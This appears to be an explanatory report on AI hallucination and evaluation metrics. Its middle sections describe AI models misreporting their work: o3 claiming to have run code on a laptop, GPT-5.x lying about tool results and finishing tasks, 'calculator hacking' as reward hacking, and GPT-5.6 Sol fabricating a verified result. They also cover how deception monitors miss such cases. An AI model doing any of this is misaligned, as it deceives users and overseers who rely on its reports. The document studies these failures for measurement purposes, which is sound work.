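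*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) looked at factual questions that a model gets right with thinking off and wrong with it on. It calls these errors "thinking-induced hallucination". According to the paper, they happen because longer thinking can't supply a missing fact but gives the model more chances to confuse one person or place with another.

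*HalluWorld* (2026) gives figures for two Claude models. A careful reader can find the answers to some of its questions in the supplied text, while other questions require the model to work out what would happen next.

| Rate of invented answers | Thinking off | Thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6, answer in the text | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Opus 4.6, answer in the text | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, what happens next | 19.7% | 24.0% |
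| Opus 4.6, what happens next | 20.1% | 25.2% |

Thinking cut errors by more than half on the first kind of question but raised them by four to five percentage points on the second. The researchers suggest that when a model has to simulate events, more reasoning gives it more chances to invent plausible steps. Thinking made almost no difference on questions that tested whether the model recognised its own uncertainty.

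These results suggest that models invent answers more often without reasoning when they could work out the answer from what they already have. Counting letters and multiplication are such tasks. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, for example, reliably counts the Ds in DEEPSEEK by spelling the word out. There is less reason to expect reasoning to help when the model lacks a fact it needs, as with the commit identifier in Claude Code.

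Tests that compare answers with thinking on and off have two weaknesses as evidence about skipped reasoning. They turn thinking off for every question, but a model with adaptive thinking skips it mainly on questions that look easy, and the effect on those questions may be larger or smaller. Turning thinking off may also fail to stop the reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) argues that models keep thinking when told not to, and tests stricter methods, such as starting the model's reply with "The answer is".

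### Reasoning models that invented more

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported that o3, released in April 2025, gave invented answers at a rate of 33% on PersonQA, a test of facts about people. The rate was 16% for the older o1 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. These results are much of the reason people think reasoning makes models invent more answers, but they can't show that reasoning caused the increase, because o1 is a reasoning model too.

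OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, though it said the cause needed more research. The figures fit this explanation. Accuracy rose from 47% for o1 to 59% for o3, so if the accuracy and error rates are both shares of all the questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100. With one point for each right answer and none for anything else, o3 averages 0.59 points per question and o1 averages 0.47. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would put o1 ahead, 0.31 to 0.26.

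OpenAI's next generation of models did not repeat the pattern. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI compared four models on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing turned on.

| Model | Reasons first | Incorrect claims | Replies with a major error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | No | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | Yes | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, fast model | No | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | Yes | 4.5% | 4.8% |

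o3 was about as error-prone as GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, while GPT-5's reasoning model made fewer than half as many incorrect claims as its fast one. These are four differently trained models, so the table can't isolate the effect of reasoning. A language model also did the grading, and it agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims. Still, the contrast between o3 and GPT-5 suggests that a high rate of invention is not an unavoidable cost of reasoning. OpenAI had specifically trained the GPT-5 reasoning model to admit when it could not complete a task.

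Even after that training, GPT-5's reasoning model often answered questions when it should have abstained. On AbstentionBench, which includes many questions with no proper answer, it abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, up from 44% for o3.

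## Invented tool results and claims of work not done

A model that invents an answer can also invent an account of how it got the answer. For example, it might reply, "I ran this in Python: 4,738 × 6,291 = 29,814,758," when the product is wrong and it never ran the calculation. The false claim about Python is a separate fault because few people redo a computer's arithmetic, so the claim removes the user's reason to check.

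In the earlier example of 100,000 runs, the model answered 1,000 times without calculating, and 950 of those answers were wrong. If it labelled those answers as uncalculated, a user could redo the 1,000 products and find all 950 errors. If it claimed to have used the calculator, the 1,000 answers would be mixed in with 95,000 genuine calculator results, and the user would have to recheck about 92 answers for every error found, even though the model's accuracy is 98.8% in both cases.

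Either fault can occur without the other. Claude added 36 and 59 correctly but then described a method it had not used. A test that marks only final answers would give it full marks. The 3D-printing agent in *AgentAM* gave unsupported answers but seldom claimed that its software had produced them.

### Code that o3 never ran

In April 2025 the AI research lab Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. An automated investigator held hundreds of conversations with each model in the study. The o3 model had no tool for running code and no laptop, but in 71 transcripts it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

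One exchange involved modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after a division. The model claimed a result of 505690622, but the correct value was 408138267. A user can hardly notice an error like this by eye. Rounding the factors gives a rough check on a product, but a remainder can change completely when the number being divided changes slightly. For example, dividing 29,806,758 by 97 leaves 16, while dividing the wrong product, 29,814,758, leaves 62. Without a computer, a user can rely only on the model's claim that it ran the code.

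Transluce warned that its prompts covered a narrow set of situations. The 71 transcripts show that the claim was not an isolated accident, but they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users would see it, because most users never ask a model to compute a large remainder.

The researchers offered several compatible hypotheses about the cause. One is that training rewarded only correct outcomes. A model trained this way gets no reward for admitting that it can't run code, just as it gets no credit for "I don't know" on most benchmarks, and it isn't penalized for a false claim about its method if its answer is right. This would explain why training failed to remove the false claims, but it is less clear whether it explains where they came from.

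Another hypothesis is that o3 was trained with tools that it later lacked. A model that always had a code tool in training would learn that a tool call and then a result follow a hard calculation, and without the tool it might still write as if both had happened. Yin and colleagues' later experiment gives this some support, since training a small model on tool tasks with written reasoning made it far more likely to invent a missing tool. The hypothesis explains the personal laptop less well, because developers train models with code tools that run on servers. The laptop more likely came from text written by human programmers.

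The last hypothesis is that models invent answers to follow-up questions about their work when their earlier reasoning has been deleted. The software around o3 deleted its reasoning between turns, so when a user asked how it had got a number, the model had the number but no record of the work. A bug in Claude Code later deleted Claude's reasoning in a similar way. Without a record, the model has to reconstruct what happened, and the most plausible source of a nine-digit remainder is code that someone ran. This can't explain a false claim in the model's first reply, because the software has not yet deleted anything.

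### Broken tools and missing images

Four months later, OpenAI acknowledged in its system card for GPT-5 that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported tasks as complete when they weren't, and fabricated past experiences. The company had tried to train these behaviors out of GPT-5's reasoning model by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for reporting that it couldn't do them. Some coding tasks needed a network connection or hardware that the model didn't have. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools, made them return error codes, or removed something the request depended on, such as an image.

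It then compared the new model with o3 in similar situations, measuring the share of replies that a grader classed as deceptive.

| Test | Obstacle | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Something made the task impossible | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing | The browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about charts | OpenAI had removed every image | 87% | 9% |

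This large fall shows that rewarding honest admissions can change what a model reports. But the tests closely resemble the training tasks, so we can't tell from them how far the change extends. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, whose unanswerable questions are less like the training tasks.

These percentages also apply only when something is broken. If browsing failed on a hypothetical 1% of requests, a model that hid the failure 11% of the time would mislead users on about 0.11% of all requests, and one that hid it 61% of the time would mislead them on about 0.61%.

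OpenAI had a monitoring model check the hidden reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of ordinary use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final GPT-5. The flags covered many kinds of deception, some of them minor. On a set of labeled conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases.

The monitor's 81% precision may not carry over to real conversations. Where deception is rarer, there are more honest replies to flag by mistake, so a smaller share of flags is correct. If the monitor still catches 84% of the real cases, GPT-5's true rate could be at most 2.5% (2.1% ÷ 0.84), assuming every flag is correct, and could be well below that if some are wrong.

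### Rates in real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI gave more precise figures in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They counted several kinds of false report in real ChatGPT conversations. They also forecast GPT-5.4's rates by having that model answer messages that users had sent to GPT-5.2. The table gives the number of incidents per 100,000 replies.

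| OpenAI's category | What it covers | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying About Tools | Misstated tool outputs and invented results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting Work Completion | Claims to have finished a task or answered a question | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claims Background Work | Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
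| Claims Real-World Experiences | First-hand experiences, possessions or contacts | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Calculator Hacking | Calculating in the browser tool while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

False reports about tools roughly tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, from about one reply in 1,540 to one in 480. Chance is very unlikely to explain the increase, because the samples included around 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. A change in what people asked for is also unlikely to explain it, because the forecast used GPT-5.2's conversations and still predicted three times GPT-5.2's rate.

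The rise may only reflect GPT-5.4 using tools more often. The figures are per reply, so a model that made three times as many tool calls, and misreported the same share of them, would show the same rise. A rate per tool call would settle this, but the paper doesn't give one. Williams and colleagues also found that rates moved from week to week while a single model was in use, and that OpenAI had changed its standing instructions during those periods.

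The counts depend on a grader, a version of GPT-5 that read each reply and the reasoning behind it. They exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files, and OpenAI's coding product, Codex. Long coding sessions depend heavily on tools, so their rate could be quite different.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published when the model was released, described an early version of the same forecasts as a further sign that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely. The tripling fits poorly with that statement, although the absolute rate stayed low, at about 0.2% of replies. Williams and colleagues made the more accurate forecast of 198.2 with an improved method after the release, but before they looked at the real results.

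OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported higher rates than GPT-5.4's in some categories of deception and lower rates in others. The estimates suggested that GPT-5.5 presented made-up facts as true more often, but OpenAI suspected that its process for removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms. OpenAI also warned of meaningful bias in all these estimates, because GPT-5.4's rates in replayed conversations differed from its rates in real ones.

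In a separate test on OpenAI's own coding work, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, nearly always in minor ways. For example, it more often acted as though existing work was its own. A programmer who relies on the model's summary could credit it with changes it never made.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast that the largest model in that family, GPT-5.6 Sol, would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, and conceal uncertainty 10% less often. OpenAI did not count false reports about tools among the significant changes. Its threshold for significance was lenient, allowing a 10% chance of a false alarm per category with no correction for testing several. With nine categories, the number that Williams and colleagues tracked, chance alone would produce about one apparent change.

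The results were less favourable in OpenAI's coding work, where GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions a user would strongly object to. OpenAI also observed it cheating on tasks and fabricating research results, although the absolute rates remained low. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence at the highest effort settings is partly responsible, and the effects were stronger when the instructions stressed persistence. A model pushed to keep going until a task is done may be more likely to report that it is done.

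These results don't form a continuous series. OpenAI changed its method so much between the last two models that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against the actual results. The evidence supports a large improvement from o3 to GPT-5 and a rise in false tool reports from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Whether the rate has gone up or down since then is uncertain.

### A search that was really a sum

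Calculator hacking, the last category in the table, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The tool did run, and the sum may well have been right, but the false impression of a search might lead a user to think that a claim had a source.

OpenAI lists the same behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests that using the calculator let GPT-5 avoid citing sources. OpenAI had instructed GPT-5 to cite its sources and had already found that it sometimes decided not to. A calculation in the browser counts as using the tool but returns no web page to cite.

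Williams and colleagues call this a new form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They don't name the reward responsible. A reward that favoured using the browser for any purpose would have this effect, because doing a trivial sum is about the easiest way to use it.

They also tested whether OpenAI could have caught the problem before GPT-5.1's release. They had the model answer messages from earlier conversations and ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour, which would have found the problem. However, the test was retrospective and involved only one behaviour, which was fairly common.

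Predicting how common calculator hacking would be was much harder. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between their replay software and the real product. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging because OpenAI has improved its method, but given the earlier error, only a count from real conversations could confirm the result.

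### Is it lying?

OpenAI calls all of this deception, and one of its categories has "lying" in its name. In ordinary speech, a liar says something they believe is false in order to mislead. OpenAI applies its label whether or not the model believes the statement is false or intends to mislead.

The main alternative explanation, which makes different predictions, is that the model has learned to write as a competent assistant would. A competent assistant who gives a nine-digit remainder has normally run some code, so the model adds a sentence about running code because that sentence is likely in this context.

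| Evidence | If the model is deceiving | If it is filling in a role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its reasoning | Contains signs that it knows the work wasn't done | Is silent on this, or assumes the work was done |
| Direction of the errors | Nearly all make the model look better | Some go the other way, such as denying a search that it did make |
| An accurate record of the tool calls in view | Makes little difference | Stops most of the false reports |
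| Invented details | Chosen to be believed | Typical of a person doing the job |

The invented laptop supports the second reading. It would be a poor lie, because anyone who knows what a chatbot is will doubt that it owns a laptop, but a programmer would ordinarily mention one. The claims of real-world experiences in the table of rates are similar.

Some later models reason in favour of deception. OpenAI tested whether a monitor could detect false reports about unreliable tools by reading only a model's reasoning. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though changes had been applied. A model that writes this has information showing that the changes were not applied, but reports that they were.

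In a similar case inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. According to OpenAI's summary, the model knew this was untrue, but the summary came from an automated monitor, so "knew" is another model's interpretation of Sol's reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in the unreliable-tools test does not fit either reading neatly. In the cases that OpenAI reviewed, the model recognised that its tools were unavailable but often treated the failure as temporary, considered workarounds or planned to be open about the problem. Its final response could still present unverified work as complete. OpenAI was bound to find few open admissions in these cases, because they were ones the monitor had missed. Still, the monitor missed more of them than it had with GPT-5.5. When a model plans to be honest and then gives a false report, it looks more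 like a failure to carry the plan into the answer than like a lie. It also means that clean-looking reasoning does not guarantee an honest reply.

The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 fits both readings, because rewarding a model for admitting failure would discourage deliberate lying and would also teach a model playing a role that a good assistant admits failure. The broken-tool results are slightly more informative. If some of the tools in that test returned error codes, as they did in training, then o3 sometimes invented information even though the error code was in its context, and a missing record can't fully explain those replies.

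Nobody seems to have reported the most useful comparison, which would vary only whether the model is given a record of its tool use. Testers could ask a model how it reached an answer, and in half the conversations first insert an accurate statement such as "No tools ran in this conversation." They should include conversations in which the model did use a tool, to see whether it ever denies real work. If the statement removed nearly all the false reports, and the remaining errors included both claims of work not done and denials of work done, deception would be a poor description of the false reports.

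On present evidence, both happen. "Lying" is a fair word when a model writes in its reasoning that it hasn't done the work and then tells the user that it has. There is much less reason to use the word for o3's claim about a laptop. The difference affects which remedy to try. Anthropic has studied models that generate statements they believe to be false, to find a way to make them truthful to the best of their knowledge. The methods that worked best used further training on general examples that discourage deception, and prompts that encourage honesty. These should help against knowing falsehoods, but a model that no longer has its earlier reasoning could be truthful to the best of its knowledge and still describe work it never did.

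For that model, a better remedy is to keep the reasoning or supply a record of the tool calls. The harness runs the calls, so it already has this record and can also show it to the user. Whichever reading is correct, the user could then see from an empty list of calls that the model had not run Python as it claimed, or from a browser call containing only a sum that it had pretended to search.

The equation in the research draft would have been harder to catch, because the record would have included a real script and a user would have had to read the code to find the problem. When someone challenged GPT-5.6 Sol about the result, the model found that the script had been given the expected answer, which had never come from the integral the model claimed to have computed.

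## Measures of best-case and repeated success

A record of tool calls shows how a model reached one answer, but not how often it answers correctly. To find that out, testers run the same task many times and count the successes. The same counts can make a model look almost perfect or quite poor, depending on how testers summarise them.

The simplest summary is average accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed. Testers can also report pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) or pass^k (all k succeed). If each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others, then

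pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a 1 in 100 million chance of failing eight times in a row, so its pass@8 is almost 100%. Its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

The table shows both measures for the two hypothetical models from the multiplication example. One usually calls its calculator, and the other answers directly half the time.

| Model | Average accuracy | pass@8 | pass^8 |
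| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers directly in 1% of runs | 98.8% | Almost 100% | 91% |
| Answers directly in half of runs | 52% | 99.7% | 0.6% |

pass@8 hardly separates the two models. It also assumes that someone can pick out the right answer. A user who gets several different eight-digit products from the weaker model would need a calculator to know which one to keep.

### Estimating the measures from repeated runs

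Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate both measures from n runs, of which c succeeded. The standard method considers every set of k runs that they could have picked from the n:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, where n must be at least k. C(c, k) of these sets contain only successes, and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. Either number is 0 if there are fewer than k runs of that kind.

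Suppose a model succeeds in 9 runs out of 10. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the runs, and 9 of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. The estimate of pass@8 is 100%, because any eight runs include a success.

The 20% estimate is lower than 0.9⁸, which is 43%, but nine successes in ten runs don't establish that the true rate is 90%. If the true rate is 90%, a ten-run test will sometimes produce ten successes, giving an estimate of 100%, and sometimes eight, giving 2%. Over many such tests the estimates average 43%, which is correct. Using c/n in place of p would give an average of 55%, which is too high.

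An estimate that jumps from 20% to 100% because of one run is not very useful for a single task. Benchmarks average the estimates over many tasks, which makes the result more stable.

### What the average hides

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how often they repeat a success. Average accuracy is 90% in each of these hypothetical test suites.

| Success rates in the suite | Average accuracy | pass@8 | pass^8 |
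| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on every task | 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | Almost 100% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, half the tasks have a pass^8 of 100% and the other half have 0.8⁸, or 17%, which averages to 58%. Repetition lowers the score only on tasks that the model sometimes fails, so at the same average success rate, pass^k is higher when the failures fall on the same few tasks. Testers therefore have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Raising the average success rate to the power k gives the lowest value pass^k could have.

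In practice, a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was roughly 50%. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task, pass^8 would be 0.4%, but if METR's pattern held over eight attempts, pass^8 would be at least about 33%.

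### τ-bench and its successors

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure whether customer service agents behave consistently. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy and use tools to look up or change records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with its expected state, so an agent that tells the customer a refund has gone through fails the task if the refund is missing from the database.

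The benchmark covers a shop and an airline. According to *CAST* (2026), a study on training agents for this kind of work, the shop has 115 tasks, such as returns, exchanges and changes of address. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the records.

GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded on fewer than half of τ-bench's tasks. On the retail tasks, the chance that eight customers making the same request would all get the right result (pass^8) was below 25%.

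Some of the benchmark's answer keys were wrong. Later researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. A wrong key can cause a correct agent to be marked wrong on every run, which lowers its average accuracy, pass@k and pass^k and makes it look consistently bad.

Several newer benchmarks build on τ-bench. τ²-bench (2025) includes customer service for a telecoms company, and τ³-bench (2026) introduces banking tasks and spoken conversations. τ-trait gives the simulated customers different personalities, and *SEATauBench* (2026) translates the setting into Southeast Asian languages.

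*SEATauBench* also divides pass^k by average accuracy to get a robustness score between 0 and 1. If we pick a random attempt and it succeeds, this ratio is the chance that the next k − 1 attempts at the same task succeed too. For a model that succeeds 90% of the time on every task, the ratio at k = 8 is 48%, so after one success the model is slightly more likely than not to fail at least once in the next seven attempts.

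Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton conducted the newest repeated tests on τ-bench's own tasks, using only the 26 airline tasks without known errors. They ran 15 models five times on each task and found only modest consistency, even in models released in 2026.

### The zero-error horizon

A model can do well on a sample of problems and still fail on easy ones outside the sample. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, the zero-error horizon, which is the largest size up to which a model solves every problem correctly. A tester fixes the model, the type of problem and the prompt, then tries every problem of each size in turn. In multiplication, the size is the larger of the two factors. A horizon of 50 means the model gets every product up to 50 × 50 right, and at least one product with 51 as its larger factor wrong.

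There are n² products up to n × n, so even a very accurate model can have a short horizon. Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each product right, however large the factors are. To reach a horizon of 26, it must get all 676 products up to 26 × 26 right, and its chance of doing so is 0.999⁶⁷⁶, or about 51%. Real models make most of their errors on larger numbers, so their horizons should be longer than this.

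The measure is attractive because one wrong answer is enough to set an upper limit, and anyone can check that the answer is wrong. Reproducing the error is harder, because a model's answers often vary even at temperature 0, although the definition assumes they don't. Rabanser and colleagues note that developers of reasoning models also don't let users set the temperature. A second test of the same model could therefore find a different horizon.

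Using a calculator instead of multiplying unaided would make a model far more accurate, but its horizon would be unlimited only if it always called the calculator, entered the right numbers and reported the result correctly. The better of the two hypothetical models above answers directly 1% of the time, and 95% of those answers are wrong. If the same rates hold for four-digit products, it has about an even chance of making at least one such error in its first 73 products. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so its horizon would almost certainly end among them.

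Skipping the calculator does no harm when the model can solve the problem without it, as GPT-OSS-120B did on many of Wu and colleagues' multiplications. The horizon of a model with a calculator depends on the first problem it gets wrong, whether it skipped the calculator or made a mistake while using it.

### METR's time horizons

The zero-error horizon works only for problems that testers can list in full. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% time horizon is the length for an 80% success rate. Neither figure is the time the model spends working, which is usually much shorter.

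METR (2026) sets out the curve, which is equivalent to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit each model's results. The 80% horizon follows from them:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon on record at the time, but an 80% horizon about the same as that of older models. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had much longer horizons at both levels.

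| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Task suite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | Original, about 170 tasks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | Newer, 228 tasks |

From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon became almost seven times as long and the 50% horizon at least 3.3 times as long. These figures don't establish that reliability is catching up with ability, because Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 16 hours is a lower limit. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the true 50% horizon were 33 hours, the ratio between Mythos Preview's two horizons would be about the same as for Opus 4.5.

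The method also changed between the two measurements. The newer suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had lowered 80% horizons in general and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. The Opus 4.5 figures in the table date from before the correction, so the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons was probably too wide. The figures were also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026).

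A more basic problem is that METR derives the 80% horizon from a single two-parameter curve fitted to all the tasks, rather than measuring it separately. Unexpected results at one end of the curve therefore affect the other. If a model starts to succeed on very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at anything.

Rare failures on easy tasks also distort the curve. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 but almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. A model that sometimes skips its reasoning or its calculator on a simple task would produce such failures, which would rightly lower its 80% horizon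 but could also raise its 50% horizon.

METR tried other reasonable curves, including one that caps the predicted success rate at 99.5% for even the shortest tasks. For recent models, these curves lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks mattered more. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. Horizons also vary by type of work, and those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

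Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating, but METR does not publish 99% horizons. With the original figures for Opus 4.5, the formula would give a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, but this number would come from the shape of the curve, not from careful testing on seven-second tasks. METR estimates that a real measurement would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

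An 80% success rate is also an average over tasks. It could mean that a model succeeds four times in five on every task of that length, which gives a pass^8 of 17%. It could also mean that the model always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest, which gives a pass^8 of 80%.

### The Princeton reliability study

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one part of reliability. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) makes this criticism of τ-bench, which doesn't test what happens when a customer words a request differently or a tool breaks. Rabanser and colleagues tried to cover these cases too, using twelve metrics across four dimensions of reliability.

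| Dimension | Metrics |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats change; when the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches the success rate; confidence is higher on successes than on failures; the Brier score, which combines the two |
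| Safety | Share of tasks with no rule broken; severity of the harm when the agent breaks one |

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each attempted the 26 τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, working with files and reasoning over several steps. The researchers ran every task five times unchanged, at temperature 0 where the developer allowed it. They also tried five rewordings of each request, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed how the tools presented their data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

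Their score for consistent outcomes, (2p − 1)², is based on the variance of a result that can only be a success or a failure. That variance, p(1 − p), peaks at 0.25 when the success rate p is 50%. To get the score, they divide the variance by this peak and subtract the result from 1. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or never, 0.36 if it succeeds one or four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds two or three times. Readers found a mistake in this calculation in an earlier version of the paper. Using only five runs makes erratic agents look slightly more consistent than they are. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but its average score over five runs is 0.2.

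The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Outcome consistency makes up a third of the consistency score and so only a ninth of the total. The researchers left safety out of the total because an average would hide rare but serious harm.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of model releases, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while an agent browsing the web can go wrong in more ways.

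The separate metrics varied much more than the total suggests. Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but some lost accuracy when the researchers merely reworded the request. Agents chose similar actions from run to run but took them in different orders. Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they would fail, and a few of the newest were worse. Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the researchers link to difficulty with exact calculation.

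The researchers acknowledge that their study's coverage is narrow. It used one harness per benchmark, and GPT-4o judged the safety violations. Agents running at a temperature above 0 may be less consistent than the results suggest. High consistency isn't always desirable, for example in a brainstorming tool.

Another objection is that reliability needs no separate measure, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current models are far from always right, and that two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If a model always fails on the same tasks, its users can learn not to give it those tasks, but they can't do this if it fails on different tasks each time.

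The reply is sound, but the consistency score still depends on accuracy. If an agent improves from never succeeding to succeeding half the time on every task, its consistency falls from 1 to 0, even though it has become more useful. Some of the lag between reliability and accuracy could therefore come from the score itself, as models go from always failing to sometimes succeeding.

Two of the study's findings fit this explanation. Some models were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks, which the researchers attribute to consistent failure. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem, but smaller models may instead fail more predictably. Reporting pass^k alongside the consistency score would help distinguish these explanations, because consistent failure doesn't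 raise pass^k, and pass^k never falls when a model gets better at a task.

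## Which measure an evaluator should report

Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the measure. Suppose an erratic model succeeds half the time on every task in a test suite, while a steady one always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. The erratic model scores 99.6% to the steady model's 60% on pass@8, which requires at least one success in eight attempts, but only 0.4% to 60% on pass^8, which requires all eight to succeed.

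The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to choose a measure that fits their purpose. Its *Best Practice* (2026) suggests average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. Official testing has so far focused more on capability than reliability. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute mainly reports pass@k when it tests models before release. Princeton researchers have asked the US standards agency NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective, because NIST's draft guidance concentrates on capability.

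### The case for testing a model at its best

AI developers publish safety policies that say what they will do if a model becomes able to, for example, help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. As *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI frame these policies around upper bounds on ability. The argument for best-case testing starts from there:

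1. A danger threshold concerns what a determined person could do with the model.
2. That person can try many times, repair the harness and keep only the attempts that worked.
3. A failure that is cheap to fix or to retry would therefore not stop them.
4. So an evaluator should not count such a failure as inability.

METR gives three reasons to expect that someone will get better performance from a model than a first test does. Someone who steals the model, or anyone if the developer releases it openly, could train it further. If many people use the model, some will try unusual prompts and tools. And the developer may have adjusted the model to fail the test while keeping most of the ability the test was meant to find.

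METR's guidelines also help identify failures that are easy to fix, which METR calls spurious. A spurious failure should recur in the same direction, and an attentive person with no expertise in the task should be able to spot and correct it. Examples include giving up early and submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of token budget left.

A model's failure to use its calculator is harder to classify. METR calls it a tradeoff and lets evaluators handle tradeoffs in either of two ways. They can correct the failure whenever it appears in the final test, or try to fix it on practice tasks and count whatever failures remain. Two teams following the same guidelines could therefore report different figures for the same model.

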